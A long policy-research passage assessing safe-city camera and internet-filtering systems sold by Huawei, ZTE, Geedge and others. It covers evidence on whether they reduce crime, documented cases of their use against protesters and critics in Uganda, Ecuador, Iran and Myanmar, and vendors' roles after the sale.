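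CSIS warned of this kind of lock-in, saying that high replacement costs could tie buyers to Huawei. Its argument applies to any vendor whose equipment won't work with a competitor's. A buyer can reduce the risk by insisting on open standards and local maintenance skills before it signs, but it has little bargaining power when the loan terms specify the supplier. Local maintenance can also fail. *Two years on, safe city cameras still inoperative* (Ilyas, 2022) reports that some cameras in Lahore were out of order for more than two years after a maintenance contractor failed to do its job.

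### Why governments buy anyway

Governments say they buy these systems mainly for security. Pakistan's interior ministry told the Supreme Court that the capital needed the latest technology against terrorist attacks. According to *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* (Jili, 2022), Kenya bought its Nairobi system after the armed group al-Shabab attacked the Westgate shopping centre, and officials saw digital technology as a way to reduce such threats. Ecuador wanted ECU-911 to put its emergency services on one platform. Autonomia Digital, otherwise very critical of ECU-911, accepts that emergency coordination improved.

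DFRLab found that price and availability also matter in Africa. A minister who can't get another loan has to choose between a Huawei system and none. The repayment schedule also favours the government that signs. In Islamabad, interest during the grace period was roughly $2.5 million a year, and later governments had to repay the principal.

These are reasonable motives, but most of them depend on the system actually making people safer.

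### Whether the systems cut crime

Vendors mostly rely on before-and-after figures. The best known is Huawei's claim that crime fell by 46 percent in Kenya, which CSIS found didn't match the police statistics. Jili adds that reported crime rose in both Nairobi and Mombasa in 2017 and 2018. CSIS also found a Huawei presentation about an "XX Safe City", where citizen satisfaction had supposedly risen from 60.2 to 98.3 percent, but nobody can check these figures because the city isn't named.

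Police statistics alone can't show whether the systems reduce crime. Crime changes for many reasons, and a system that makes it easier to call the police may lead people to report more crimes. Ecuador's government credited ECU-911 with much of the fall in homicides between 2009 and 2017, but police reforms and social programmes took place in the same years. Violence rose to unprecedented levels from 2020, while the cameras were still in place.

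The IDS survey casts doubt on whether the systems reduce terrorism in Africa, as well as crime, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. *AI Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that court records also showed few prosecutions based on footage. These findings seriously weaken the sales claim, but without official measurements they don't prove that the systems have no effect.

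Better evidence comes from studies that compare streets with cameras to similar streets without them. *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Gómez, Mejía and Tobón, 2020) covers 587 camera sites in Medellín, Colombia, where the city's choice of locations was close to random. Reported crime fell by 19 percent and arrests by 11 percent, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Video Surveillance Cameras in Medellín*. Crime didn't noticeably change in the surrounding areas. The cameras prevented an estimated 67 crimes a month, or about one per site every nine months. Sites had cameras for an average of only ten months, so the effect could have faded later.

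Medellín hadn't added staff to watch the new cameras, and prosecutors couldn't use the footage. Gómez and colleagues therefore concluded that the cameras worked by deterring offenders rather than by putting them in prison. If so, the benefit came from people seeing the cameras, not from facial recognition or a command centre.

The closest thing to a causal test of a whole safe city system probably comes from Montevideo, Uruguay. Police officers there continuously watched cameras on 277 street segments and sent patrols, which arrived in five minutes on average. *Police‐Monitored Cameras and Crime* (Munyo and Rossi, 2020) compared changes in crime on those streets with changes in a control group outside the city. It found a fall of about 20 percent and no sign that crime had moved elsewhere. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* rates the study as moderately rigorous.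 The Inter-American Development Bank's *Safe City* attributes the result to the cameras and increased police presence together, so the cameras alone may have achieved less.

Uruguay's interior ministry had claimed that the cameras cut crime by 50 percent in the first year, according to Security World's *Installation of Surveillance Cameras Cuts Crime 50% in Montevideo* (2014). That is two and a half times the controlled estimate.

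The results in Medellín and Montevideo are similar even though only Montevideo had officers watching the screens. This suggests that live monitoring may add little, but the cities and methods differ too much for a confident conclusion. Neither study isolates any effect of facial recognition, number plate tracking or links to government registers, the features that make safe city systems expensive.

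Cameras have done less well in many other places. The Campbell Collaboration, a research network, reviewed 44 studies and found a small and statistically insignificant effect on crime in streets and other public spaces, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Video surveillance cameras*. The best results were in car parks, where vehicle theft fell by 51 percent. Tobon, one of the Medellín researchers, updated a 2019 systematic review by Piza and colleagues and called the evidence inconclusive. Some studies he lists found significant falls in crime of 18 to 57 percent, while others found increases of up to 24 percent.

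Poor research may explain some of this variation in results. Alexandrie notes in *Surveillance cameras and crime* that many evaluations used weak designs, sometimes without any comparison area. In a British study of 13 camera projects, recorded crime fell substantially in six, but only two of those falls were statistically significant. A buyer could hope for crime to fall by about a fifth on the streets with cameras, but shouldn't count on it. There is no good evidence that the AI features would make the fall larger.

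Cameras can also help detectives after a crime. In July 2022 a police spokesman told Dawn that Islamabad's system had not prevented any crimes in six years, but had helped solve 3,785 cases. The capital's police had registered 57,719 cases since the start of 2016, so the cameras helped solve about 7 percent of them. Prevention was never very likely, because the control room had 70 screens for 1,997 cameras and 72 people to watch them in shifts.

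## How camera networks are turned on protesters, journalists and opposition politicians

Repurposing means using a system bought for one stated aim, such as crime control, for another, such as watching political opponents. The IDS researchers say African governments do this frequently, according to the South China Morning Post. The public evidence varies widely between countries. In some, officials have admitted repurposing systems, while in others researchers know only that a city had cameras and that security forces later seized activists there.

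A government rarely needs new equipment to repurpose a camera network. It can send the video to another agency, search the recordings after a demonstration, choose camera sites for political reasons, or tell the police to enforce a different kind of rule.

It is much harder to show that a camera led to an arrest. An investigator would need evidence that police searched the footage or received an alert, that this gave them a name or a location, and that they didn't already have it from an informant or a phone. Hardly any published case includes evidence of all three.

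### Ecuador: an intelligence agency watches the emergency cameras

Ecuador's government said that ECU-911's cameras sent footage to the police, who reviewed it by hand. *Made in China, Exported to the World*, a New York Times investigation (Mozur, Kessel and Chan, 2019), found that the footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency, Senain. Under Rafael Correa, the president who had bought the system, Senain had long followed and intimidated his opponents.

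The reporters made part of this discovery by accident. Kessel (2019), in *In a Secret Bunker in the Andes*, describes going to an unmarked Senain bunker to interview the agency's head, Colonel Jorge Costa. Kessel adjusted what he thought was a dimmer switch, but the switch turned what looked like a wall into a window, and what he saw through it gave the reporters their breakthrough.

This is strong evidence that Senain had the video, but much weaker evidence of what the agency did with it. Activists, dissidents and journalists told Kessel's team that the government used ECU-911 for spying, while officials credited it with a massive fall in crime. The intelligence official whom Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane interviewed said her agency rarely used it.

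President Lenín Moreno, Correa's successor, said in April 2019 that the previous government had used ECU-911 for espionage and that his own did not. His interior minister, María Paula Romo, said the authorities used people's information only for security purposes. Flores reports both statements in *We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador*. Moreno was feuding with Correa and had reason to blame him. The Times also described the link to the intelligence agency in the present tense, almost two years after Correa had left office. Huawei, which built the system with CEIEC, said it was not responsible for how governments use its technology, according to *Hecho en China y exportado a Ecuador*, the Mexican university UNAM's summary of the investigation.

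Anaís Córdova, a campaigner who worked on Access Now's research in Ecuador, told Flores that the authorities used cameras and mobile phone sensors to locate environmental activists, especially people close to Yasunidos, a group that opposed oil drilling in the Yasuní reserve. She said several news reports proved it, but she didn't describe a case in which a camera led officers to a particular person. The authorities could also have relied mainly on the phone sensors.

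The evidence from Ecuador establishes that agents had access to the cameras and probably made some political use of them, but not that the cameras led to any arrest. Such surveillance needs little technology, since an agent who already knows where a critic lives can watch the street outside on camera without facial recognition.

Police can also pass footage to people outside the government. In Serbia, opponents of President Aleksandar Vučić say the police leak video of protests to friendly media, which publish the pictures with participants' names. CBS News' *Chinese facial recognition tech installed in nations vulnerable to abuse* reports that the police deny abusing Belgrade's Huawei system in this way, and that Huawei says it complies with the law wherever it does business. If the accusation is true, police could punish protesters by exposing them, without making any arrests.

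### Uganda: police search the footage after a protest

Before the Kampala cameras were fully installed, Ugandan opposition leaders predicted that they would be used against them. In August 2019 Ingrid Turinawe, of the Forum for Democratic Change, told Reuters that the project was "a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us". The police said it would reduce violent crime.

On 18 November 2020, during the election campaign, security forces arrested the opposition presidential candidate Robert Kyagulanyi, the singer known as Bobi Wine. Protests and riots broke out, and 54 people died in two days, according to Amnesty International's *Uganda 2020*. On the second day, Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020) reported that police would arrest rioters as soon as they identified them from video.

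The police then confirmed that they had used the Huawei cameras. Four accounts of the arrests differ in an important way:

| Account | People arrested | How many police tracked with Huawei's system |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz Africa, reproduced by the AI Incident Database | more than 836 | some |
| ADF | 830 | some |
| Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses* | more than 836 | all |
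| The Observer's *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020) | more than 1,000 | all |

Biometric Update cites Quartz Africa as its source, so it seems to have dropped the word "some". The Observer, a Kampala newspaper, wrote two weeks after the protests and may have had a later count of arrests, but its claim that facial recognition tracked everyone arrested goes well beyond what the police confirmed.

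"Some" could mean five people or 500. The police also had other ways to find suspects. According to Kampala Post, protesters already in custody were helping to identify accomplices and hideouts, and security agencies had covertly deployed officers to look for ringleaders. Nor does the confirmation show that the software recognised anyone's face. Officers may have recognised people themselves while watching the recordings, or followed a number plate.

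Uganda is still the best documented case of cameras contributing to protest arrests, because the police said so publicly, though doing so did not obviously go against their interests. They also had plenty of staff to review the footage. President Museveni wrote that Kampala had 83 operating centres and 522 operators, according to ADF. That is about one operator for every six of the 3,200 planned cameras, before allowing for shifts, compared with one for every 28 in Islamabad.

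The Ugandan government would say that this was ordinary policing. Its information minister condemned the events as riots, and safe city systems are sold for tasks like finding someone who looted a shop. Whether the arrests count as repurposing depends on how many of the 836 had done nothing except protest, and there is no public breakdown. Amnesty says security forces, including armed people in plain clothes, shot most of those who died in that campaign's protests and riots. The cameras presumably recorded some of the gunmen, so one test of the government's defence is whether police searched for those men too, as a force using the cameras only against crime would have done.

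Huawei's senior managers couldn't be reached, but an unnamed official told The Observer that the company's work ended with installation. Reports that Huawei technicians helped intercept Kyagulanyi's messages are about his phone, not the cameras.

In his April 2026 CIVICUS interview, Wakabi accused Uganda of using the system against the government's opponents, but he gave no example from the January 2026 election campaign. The 2020 police confirmation is therefore still much stronger evidence than anything he says about the latest vote.

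### Mozambique: cameras where the opposition is strong

A government can also pursue political aims through its choice of where to put the cameras. Wakabi says Mozambique has reportedly installed smart cameras in areas where political opposition is strong, and CMS repeats this finding from the IDS report as fact.

Global Voices' *Welcome to Mozambique* (2016) summarises an investigation by the newspaper Canal de Moçambique, which found that the government was installing 450 cameras in Maputo, the capital, and neighbouring Matola. The cameras were part of a wider project that reportedly included plans to wiretap the public. The government gave the contract without competitive bidding to a company owned by a son of former president Armando Guebuza, and that company hired ZTE to do the work.

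But a corrupt-looking contract and a wiretapping plan don't show why the government chose particular streets. Large cities like Maputo and Matola tend to have more crime and traffic as well as more opposition voters, so a police force with no political motive would probably put its first cameras there too.

A better test would compare neighbourhoods within the two cities. It would be fairly good evidence of political targeting if opposition areas had more cameras than government strongholds with similar crime, traffic and population. A researcher would need the camera locations, local crime figures and election results by polling station. None of the accounts above makes this comparison, and neither Wakabi nor CMS names anyone whom police arrested with the cameras' help, so political placement in Mozambique is plausible but unproven.

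Córdova told Flores that Shushufindi, an oil town in Ecuador's Amazon, has an absurd number of cameras for its population. The government may have wanted to watch opponents of drilling, or just to protect expensive equipment from theft.

### Iran and Myanmar: the government widens the purpose

Iran's government has openly used its cameras to enforce the law requiring women to cover their hair in public. Many women stopped complying after September 2022, when Mahsa Amini died in police custody and protests spread across the country. A UN fact-finding mission later found that the state had expanded camera coverage in public places to check whether women, including women in cars, were obeying the law. The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report on Oppression of Women in Iran* reproduces this finding.

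Much of this surveillance relies on number plates. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes Nazer, an app the police offer to officers and vetted members of the public. To report a woman with uncovered hair in a car, a user enters the car's number plate and the place, date and time. The app alerts the police and sends the car's registered owner a text message threatening to impound the car if the owner ignores the warning. In September 2024 the police extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport. The mission obtained a copy of the app, so the evidence for how it works is unusually good.

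The app makes it harder to tell what the cameras did, because a woman who receives a text may not know whether a road camera or another driver reported her. The mission stated that cameras were in use, but National Herald's *Iran using surveillance to target women violating headscarf law* said only that officials "are believed" to use them on major roads. The facial recognition software at the gate of Amirkabir University in Tehran is also only a reported case.

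In the second half of 2024, Iranian courts sentenced women to punishments that included flogging, sometimes based on "pictures submitted by the police", the UN Human Rights Council reports. The pictures may have come from street cameras or from officers' phones. In July 2024 a police officer shot at a moving car and hit Arezou Badri, a 31-year-old passenger, who was reportedly left paralysed. The police already had the car on record for headscarf violations, according to The Iran Primer. It isn't clear whether the violations were recorded by a camera or reported by an officer or an app user.

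By March 2025 the mission had preserved more than 38,000 items of evidence and interviewed 287 victims, witnesses and others. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. Iran's government had answered only five of the mission's 36 requests for information, and its answers did not include the underlying records. The government did comment on the draft report, for example disputing that women could face the death penalty under a planned headscarf law.

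That law would increase the use of surveillance, but it was still waiting for the president's signature in March 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). Enforcement continued without it, because Iran's older headscarf rules already allowed arrests and prosecutions. Women in Tehran and two provinces kept receiving warning texts, and officials counted more than 97,500 public warnings over the 2025 New Year holiday.

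The same report covers the protests that began in December 2025, after which one rights organisation estimated that Iran had arrested more than 50,000 people. The mission's preliminary findings don't link those arrests to cameras. Iran clearly has the means to search footage for protesters, but that alone doesn't show that cameras led to these arrests.

In Myanmar, the army gained control of a new camera network when it seized power on 1 February 2021. Human Rights Watch reported that March that Naypyidaw, the capital, had switched on a safe city system in December 2020, with 335 Huawei cameras that could check faces and number plates against a wanted list. Within two weeks of taking power, the army had suspended parts of the privacy law, including protection against surveillance without a warrant. Huawei told Human Rights Watch that it had supplied standard equipment and that the recognition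 software wasn't its own.

Reuters, citing people with direct knowledge of the plans, reported in July 2022 that Myanmar's junta was extending Chinese-made cameras to more cities. Both accounts mainly describe what the army could do and intended to do, not arrests traced to a camera. The episode still matters for buyers with a good human rights record, because an elected government launched the Naypyidaw system and the army took it over less than two months later.

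### Kenya and Zimbabwe: cameras nearby, cause unknown

Kenya's security forces reportedly abducted and tortured people they suspected of organising anti-government protests, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Kenya* (2026). CMS writes in its summary of the IDS report that Kenya used surveillance to monitor activists during the 2024 and 2025 protests and that several of them were later abducted.

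The abductors may not have used the cameras to find their victims. "Surveillance" covers phones and social media as well as cameras, and the people Human Rights Watch describes included social media activists, who are often easy to find from their accounts. Kenya's cameras are also concentrated in Nairobi and Mombasa. Jili reports that Huawei and Safaricom, the country's largest phone company, were responsible for operating and maintaining the system. Until an investigator establishes whether the abductors used video, phone records or something simpler, such as an informant, we can't learn much about safe city systems from the abductions.

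Some claims about facial recognition in Zimbabwe are stronger than the evidence given for them. Government critics there "fear" that the authorities are using it to target them, according to CMS's summary of the IDS report. But Wakabi, who co-edited that report, told CIVICUS that Zimbabwe is using facial recognition to suppress dissent and to identify and monitor activists. He described no specific case in the interview, though he may have evidence that he didn't mention.

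Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) describes Huawei and Hikvision installing facial recognition cameras in Zimbabwe's main cities. Activists have objected to a planned new district outside Harare that would need facial recognition. The government says the project is meant to curb crime and keep residents safe, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt faces criticism over biometric surveillance project for new smart city*.

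The Zimbabwean cases that name individuals involve phones. Kisakye, writing in The Observer, summarises a report by the Ugandan rights group Unwanted Witness, which says the authorities used interception technology from a company called Circles to track the journalist Hopewell Chin'ono and the opposition leader Jacob Ngarivhume. Specific cases involving journalists usually concern spyware or phone interception, although many accounts list journalists among the targets of smart cities. That makes sense, since a phone can reveal a journalist's sources and messages, whereas a street camera mostly shows where she went.

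### The chilling effect

Cameras may also suppress protest without any arrests, if people stay away because they expect to be identified later. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people give up something lawful because they fear being watched and punished for it. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the IDS report's chapter on Algeria, warns that expanding surveillance could deter demonstrations like those that helped bring political change there in 2019 and 2021. CMS summarises the argument that the possibility of being identified is enough to deter people, even where nobody can confirm that cameras led to an arrest.

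Interviews are the most common way to study how this surveillance affects people. Wakabi told CIVICUS that activists and journalists censor themselves and are less willing to attend protests, and that civil society organisations report more anxiety about their members' safety. Interviews are useful for learning how fear changes behaviour, such as by making people stay at home or leave their phones behind, but they are a poor way to measure how many people it affects. Researchers mostly talk to activists, who have more to fear than the average citizen and may have a campaign to support. They are unlikely to interview someone who gave up politics years ago because of the cameras.

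A survey can reach ordinary citizens. One good design asks all respondents whether they would attend a peaceful rally, but first tells a randomly chosen half that the square has facial recognition cameras. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 percent of the 500 people not told about the cameras say they would go, compared with 34 percent of the 500 who are told. The estimated chilling effect is six percentage points, but with samples of this size the true figure could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 12. Even a precise estimate would measure only what people say they would do, and in a repressive country some respondents will suspect that the interviewer works for the government.

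Researchers could instead compare actual turnout in places with and without cameras. But governments may put cameras where they expect protests, in which case the places differ from the start. Fear of cameras is also hard to separate from other fears. Someone who stayed at home in Kampala after November 2020 may have been thinking about facial recognition, but 54 people had just died, which seems a more pressing reason to stay home.

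Cameras don't always keep people at home. Kenyans protested again in 2025 despite the abductions, and millions of Iranians took to the streets in January 2026, after years of increasing surveillance. In Belgrade a protester climbed a pole and taped over a camera lens. These examples suggest that anger can outweigh a chilling effect, though the crowds might have been larger without the cameras. The effect is probably strongest for smaller, riskier activities, such as a journalist meeting a source, where one identification can do a lot of damage and there is no crowd to hide in.

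### Why cases go uncounted, and why others are overread

Most misuse of cameras probably never becomes public. Someone whom police find through a camera has no way of knowing it unless they tell her. Police can also use footage as a tip, then rely on a witness or a confession in court. The small number of prosecutions based on footage in the IDS survey could mean either that the cameras are of little use or that police use them in ways that don't show up in court.

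Victims who suspect a camera have few places to complain. None of the 11 African countries in the IDS survey gives citizens adequate means of redress for surveillance errors, according to ADF Magazine. Wakabi adds that parliaments and the public rarely know how the systems operate or who has access to the data, which makes abuse hard to detect. The known cases came out through luck or unusual sources. A reporter touched the wrong switch in Ecuador, Uganda's police talked to the press, and UN investigators obtained Iran's app. Countries with no independent press and no foreign investigators may appear free of abuse only because nobody has been able to check.

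The shortage of cases also leads to overstated claims, because writers rely heavily on the few that exist. One retelling changed Uganda's 836 arrests to 836 camera-based arrests. Repetition also makes claims look better supported than they are. Several summaries mention the camera network's link to Ecuador's intelligence agency, but all rely on the same New York Times investigation.

Campaign reports can also confuse different technologies. According to Kisakye, Unwanted Witness says the state uses cameras to follow a person's movements before hacking his phone with spyware. The method is plausible, but Kisakye's Ugandan example is about hacked accounts, and the report attributes mass arrests around an election to hacking, while police credited the cameras for arrests around the same election. Kisakye's summary also says Kampala has 1,800 cameras, which is Huawei's figure for Nairobi and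 far below the 3,200 that Reuters reported. Such errors don't make the group's concerns wrong, but they are a reason to look for a second source.

Search logs could settle many of these disputes. If a system records who searched for which face or number plate, and when, an independent investigator could compare the log with arrest records. Uganda's police could then show how many of the 836 people they had used the cameras to find, and Kenya could show whether anyone had searched for the activists before they disappeared.

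## What vendors do after the sale

A vendor's technicians may be able to read those search logs, because they often keep working alongside the police once a system is running. In 2019, Uganda's government confirmed that Huawei technicians were working with its police and intelligence agencies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation by Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019), though a Huawei official in Uganda said in 2020 that the company's work ended with installation.

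How much a vendor learns about how its system is used depends on the contract and the system's design. The table gives a rough idea of what the vendor could see at each stage and what it could refuse to do.

| Stage | What the vendor could see | What it could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Camera sites and links to police databases | To connect a register or add a function |
| Training | Which agencies send people and what they ask to learn | To train an intelligence unit |
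| Resident technicians | Daily use, perhaps including individual searches | To help with a particular search |
| Maintenance | Faults, and often data on the machines under repair | Spare parts and repairs |
| Updates and licences | Which functions the buyer uses or pays for | New functions or a renewal |
| Remote access | Anything the connection reaches | To keep the service running |

Training can start before the buyer signs a contract. By May 2017, a year before Uganda's $126 million deal, Ugandan police had sent dozens of officers to Beijing and to Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, where executives described surveillance systems the company had built elsewhere. Ugandan officials told Parkinson and colleagues that the executives recommended looking at Algeria's system. A Ugandan team went to Algeria in September, and one official said they had discussed hacking opposition figures. Huawei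 replied that it had never sold a safe city system in Algeria, but the reporters had read a classified report in which Ugandan and Algerian forces called the system Huawei's.

### The allegations in Uganda and Zambia

The Journal's main allegation was that Huawei technicians personally helped Uganda and Zambia spy on government opponents. In Uganda the target was Bobi Wine, two years before the protests over his arrest. In December 2018 a six-man police unit in Kampala was ordered to read his encrypted messages. The officers had spyware but failed for days to access them. Security officials said the unit then asked Huawei staff in the same offices for help, and the staff used the spyware to get into Wine's WhatsApp group within two days. The messages listed 11 lawmakers he planned to bring on stage at a concert. Police swarmed the venue and arrested dozens of people.

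Huawei didn't make the spyware. The Journal first identified it as Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, but changed the description to "Pegasus-style" after NSO denied the claim, according to SiliconANGLE's *Huawei employees allegedly helped African governments spy on opponents* (2019). The corrected article doesn't name the maker, though it says five Israeli government technicians trained the Ugandans.

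In Zambia the targets were bloggers on a news site that criticised President Edgar Lungu. Two officials in the Cybercrime Crack Squad, a unit at the telecoms regulator, said Huawei staff found the bloggers' phone numbers through their Facebook pages and located the phones with another company's spyware. In April 2019 two technicians reportedly showed the phones' positions on laptops in the office of the president's press secretary, and Huawei staff then helped direct the police who made the arrests. The officials also said Huawei employed about half of the 40 people at the data centre where the squad worked.

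Parkinson and colleagues relied heavily on unnamed security officials, but they also read internal police documents that identified the engineers in Uganda. One official showed them screenshots of Wine's group chat. The screenshots suggest that the police had the messages, but an informer in the group could have supplied them. The claim that Huawei staff broke into the chat therefore depends mainly on what the officials said.

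The Zambian allegation has better public support. Four months before the Journal's article, the ruling party wrote on Facebook that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked and arrested four bloggers, as The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019) points out. The party's spokesman later told the Journal on the record that the regulator worked with Huawei to find people who spread "fake news". The party may have been boasting to frighten other critics, but it had no obvious reason to mention Huawei if the company wasn't involved.

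Both governments denied the story. A Ugandan presidential spokesman called it "totally false" and Zambia's government spokeswoman called it malicious, according to SecurityWeek's *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents*. Huawei said an internal investigation had cleared its employees and that it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" for such work. Its lawyer also sent the Journal a letter of complaint, according to Klein's *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*. Huawei also said it had never sold a safe city system in Zambia, but *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (Woodhams, 2019) lists Zambia among the countries with such a contract. Woodhams's article, published a month after the Journal's, repeats the allegations and denials without new evidence on either case.

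The Journal found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew about the help or approved it. Nor did it find that the technicians were spying for Beijing, or that anything special about Huawei's networks had made the interception possible. One Ugandan official said the operation would have been impossible without the technicians, and a Zambian official said his colleagues had "nowhere near the expertise". If the officials were telling the truth, both operations depended on the technicians' skill, and the technicians could have stopped them by declining to help. Huawei's code of conduct already banned this kind of work, but someone in a police building thousands of kilometres from headquarters would have had to apply it.

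### Venezuela's fatherland card

In Venezuela, the vendor's continuing work included building the control system. The government links an identity card, the "fatherland card", to subsidised food, pensions and medicine. A Reuters investigation reprinted in Taipei Times (2018) found that as many as 18 million people, more than half the population, had the card.

Venezuelan officials visited ZTE in Shenzhen in 2008 and saw cards with radio chips that could track their holders' location. Venezuela then agreed to pay a Cuban state company $172 million for six million such cards, or about $29 each, but the project stalled. When the government returned to the idea in 2016, it judged the chips too expensive. ZTE instead developed printed QR codes, at less than $3 per account. These could not track location, but they still linked each card to a database record.

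Hackers broke into that database in May 2017 and deleted President Nicolás Maduro's account. The government then hired ZTE to build a central database and a payment app, as part of a $70 million national security programme. About a dozen ZTE developers worked on the database's capacity and security, and a ZTE team was still inside the state telecoms company, Cantv, in late 2018. ZTE had also been centralising the government's video surveillance since 2016.

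According to employees and screenshots, the records included party membership and whether a person had voted. The hackers' screenshots from before the data moved to ZTE's servers already showed attendance at ruling party events. ZTE therefore strengthened a database that already tracked political activity, and its embedded staff had a good chance to notice. The head of its Venezuelan unit told Reuters, "We are just developing our market," and said ZTE had no role in how the government collected or used the data.

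The card gave officials power over people who needed help. Benito Urrea, a 76-year-old diabetic, said a state doctor had refused him insulin because he hadn't enrolled. After the May 2018 election, government offices sent lists of employees to Cantv to find out who had voted. The database didn't record how anyone voted, but one food programme organiser said managers had told her to warn people that it could.

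The OAS's *Preliminary Report on the Venezuelan Migrant and Refugee Crisis in the Region* also calls the card a tool of social control, but its most important evidence comes from the same Reuters investigation. The reporters had contracts, internal documents and interviews with dozens of current and former employees, so this case is better documented than the allegations in Uganda.

### The Geedge leak

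Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, sells governments internet filtering that resembles the Great Firewall, China's national censorship system. A 2025 leak of its files provides an unusually full record of after-sale work, though Geedge isn't a safe city vendor. InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the leak, counts more than 100,000 documents. The leak also includes source code, and *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first source code leak from a commercial product of its kind.

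Geedge's equipment goes into telecoms companies' data centres, where it can monitor traffic and block websites and apps. Kazakhstan was the first foreign government to buy it. Work started in Ethiopia around 2021 and in Pakistan and Myanmar in 2023, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025).

In Myanmar, Geedge adapted the system to what the junta wanted to block. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) reports that technicians visited in 2022 to survey the networks, train officials and demonstrate how to block virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship. Geedge also supplied a list of 55 apps to block first. The number of telecoms companies taking part rose from six in 2022 to at least 13 by 2024.

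Geedge expected to support its system in Myanmar for more than three years. The country's communications ministry received a free three-year warranty, with monthly updates and visiting technicians. Geedge then expected the ministry to buy a support package that included two engineers on site. If the warranty started in 2023, it ran out in 2026. According to *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025), Geedge has also advertised jobs with foreign postings of three to six months.

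Accounts differ on how much remote access Geedge has to its clients' systems. Global Voices, summarising InterSecLab, says Geedge staff manage the systems from China and share data on clients' internet users with students at a Chinese research laboratory. Tong and Cai say Geedge updates the core software from China, while the client's own staff decide what to block. But Justice For Myanmar thinks the network that controls Myanmar's equipment is probably cut off from the internet. Geedge may have more access in some countries than in others, or its technicians may carry updates into Myanmar by hand. This evidence doesn't show that the company can watch or switch off every client's system.

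The leak is also better evidence of what the system can do than of what happened to particular people. The system can track individual users and locate their phones, but Tong and Cai found no direct evidence that Myanmar had used it to target activists or journalists.

### European and North American parts

Sandvine, a Canadian company, provided the technology for the first version of Pakistan's internet filter in 2018. It left in 2023, and Geedge, a Chinese company, replaced it. The new version also used products from Niagara Networks, an American company, and Thales, a French one. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces the suppliers through trade databases and the Geedge leak.

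*Shadows of Control* (Amnesty International, 2025) reports that the early version of Geedge's system in Pakistan reused Western equipment that was already there, including Sandvine hardware and Niagara devices that copy traffic from fibre-optic cables. A Pakistani company that had received Sandvine equipment helped install and maintain the new system. Sandvine, now called AppLogic Networks, said it hadn't known of Geedge and that any reused hardware was off-the-shelf equipment with no special capability.

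Thales makes the licensing software that Geedge uses to set time limits on clients' access. Amnesty International says Geedge's machines won't run without it, while Thales says Geedge's software doesn't depend on it. Even if Amnesty is right about the machines in Pakistan, Geedge could presumably switch to another licensing product, since it writes its own software. Thales might delay Geedge by cutting it off, but probably not for long.

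A second Pakistani system intercepts calls and messages and can monitor more than four million people at once. Amnesty found that most of the system's technology came from the German company Utimaco and from Datafusion, which is based in the United Arab Emirates. Both companies answered Amnesty's early questions but not its later letters about the findings.

Suppliers of parts usually know less than the vendor about where their products end up. A ZTE document showed that ZTE had installed storage units from Dell, an American company, in Venezuela. Dell said it sold to ZTE in China but not in Venezuela, and knew of no sale to Cantv. Geedge also builds on free open-source software, which has no seller who could refuse to supply it.

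Western money was involved too. Standard Chartered, a British bank, lent Uganda $104 million of the $126 million for its Huawei system. In Myanmar, British, Norwegian and Danish development funds put about $40 million into Frontiir, an internet provider that appears in the Geedge files. Frontiir denies having Geedge equipment, but Justice For Myanmar and InterSecLab concluded from the files that the denial is false.

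### Why vendors rarely refuse

A technician who refuses to help with one search leaves the rest of the system working. Withholding maintenance is slower and much less precise. When cameras in Ecuador broke, ambulance crews lost the use of them along with an intelligence agency.

The effect of stopping updates depends on the product. Old face recognition software keeps working, though less accurately than newer versions. Internet filters need more frequent updates because people move to new VPNs. Geedge pools the VPN addresses it discovers in all its client countries. A government it cut off would lose this valuable source, though local staff could still add addresses themselves.

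An expiring licence could be a stronger means of control if the software stops working when the vendor doesn't renew it. But buyers can negotiate for longer terms. Myanmar's software came with "long-term authorization", according to Geedge's documents.

Sandvine's departure from Pakistan is the clearest example of a vendor withdrawing, but it did little to limit censorship. Geedge arrived the same year, found equipment it could use and increased the system's capacity. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025) reports that Sandvine left amid growing scrutiny of its work, before the United States put it on the Entity List in February 2024. The company later left several dozen other countries and came off the list that October. Access Now's *From Sandvine to AppLogic Networks* criticizes the company for not being open about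 its withdrawal from Egypt, which makes it hard to know what it left behind there.

Telecoms operators in Myanmar had a similar problem. After the 2021 coup, Norway's Telenor and Qatar's Ooredoo sold their networks to companies with military links, as Poetranto (2026) describes in *The Architecture of Digital Repression*. Both networks appear in the Geedge files. Campaigners have filed a complaint with the Norwegian police, alleging that Telenor's subsidiary transferred interception equipment to a military-linked company. An owner that leaves without removing or disabling such equipment may give the government more control.

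Vendors also have commercial reasons to stay. Support brings in money for years, and a company that switched off one police force's system would alarm its other customers. Chinese vendors face less pressure from their own government to refuse service than Sandvine faced from Washington. A Chinese embassy official accompanied the Ugandan officers to Shenzhen, and Geedge's co-founder, Fang Binxing, has said he started the company in response to China's policy of encouraging firms to expand abroad. Tong and Cai found no explicit state orders in the leak, but commercial reasons would be enough for Geedge to keep serving a paying client.

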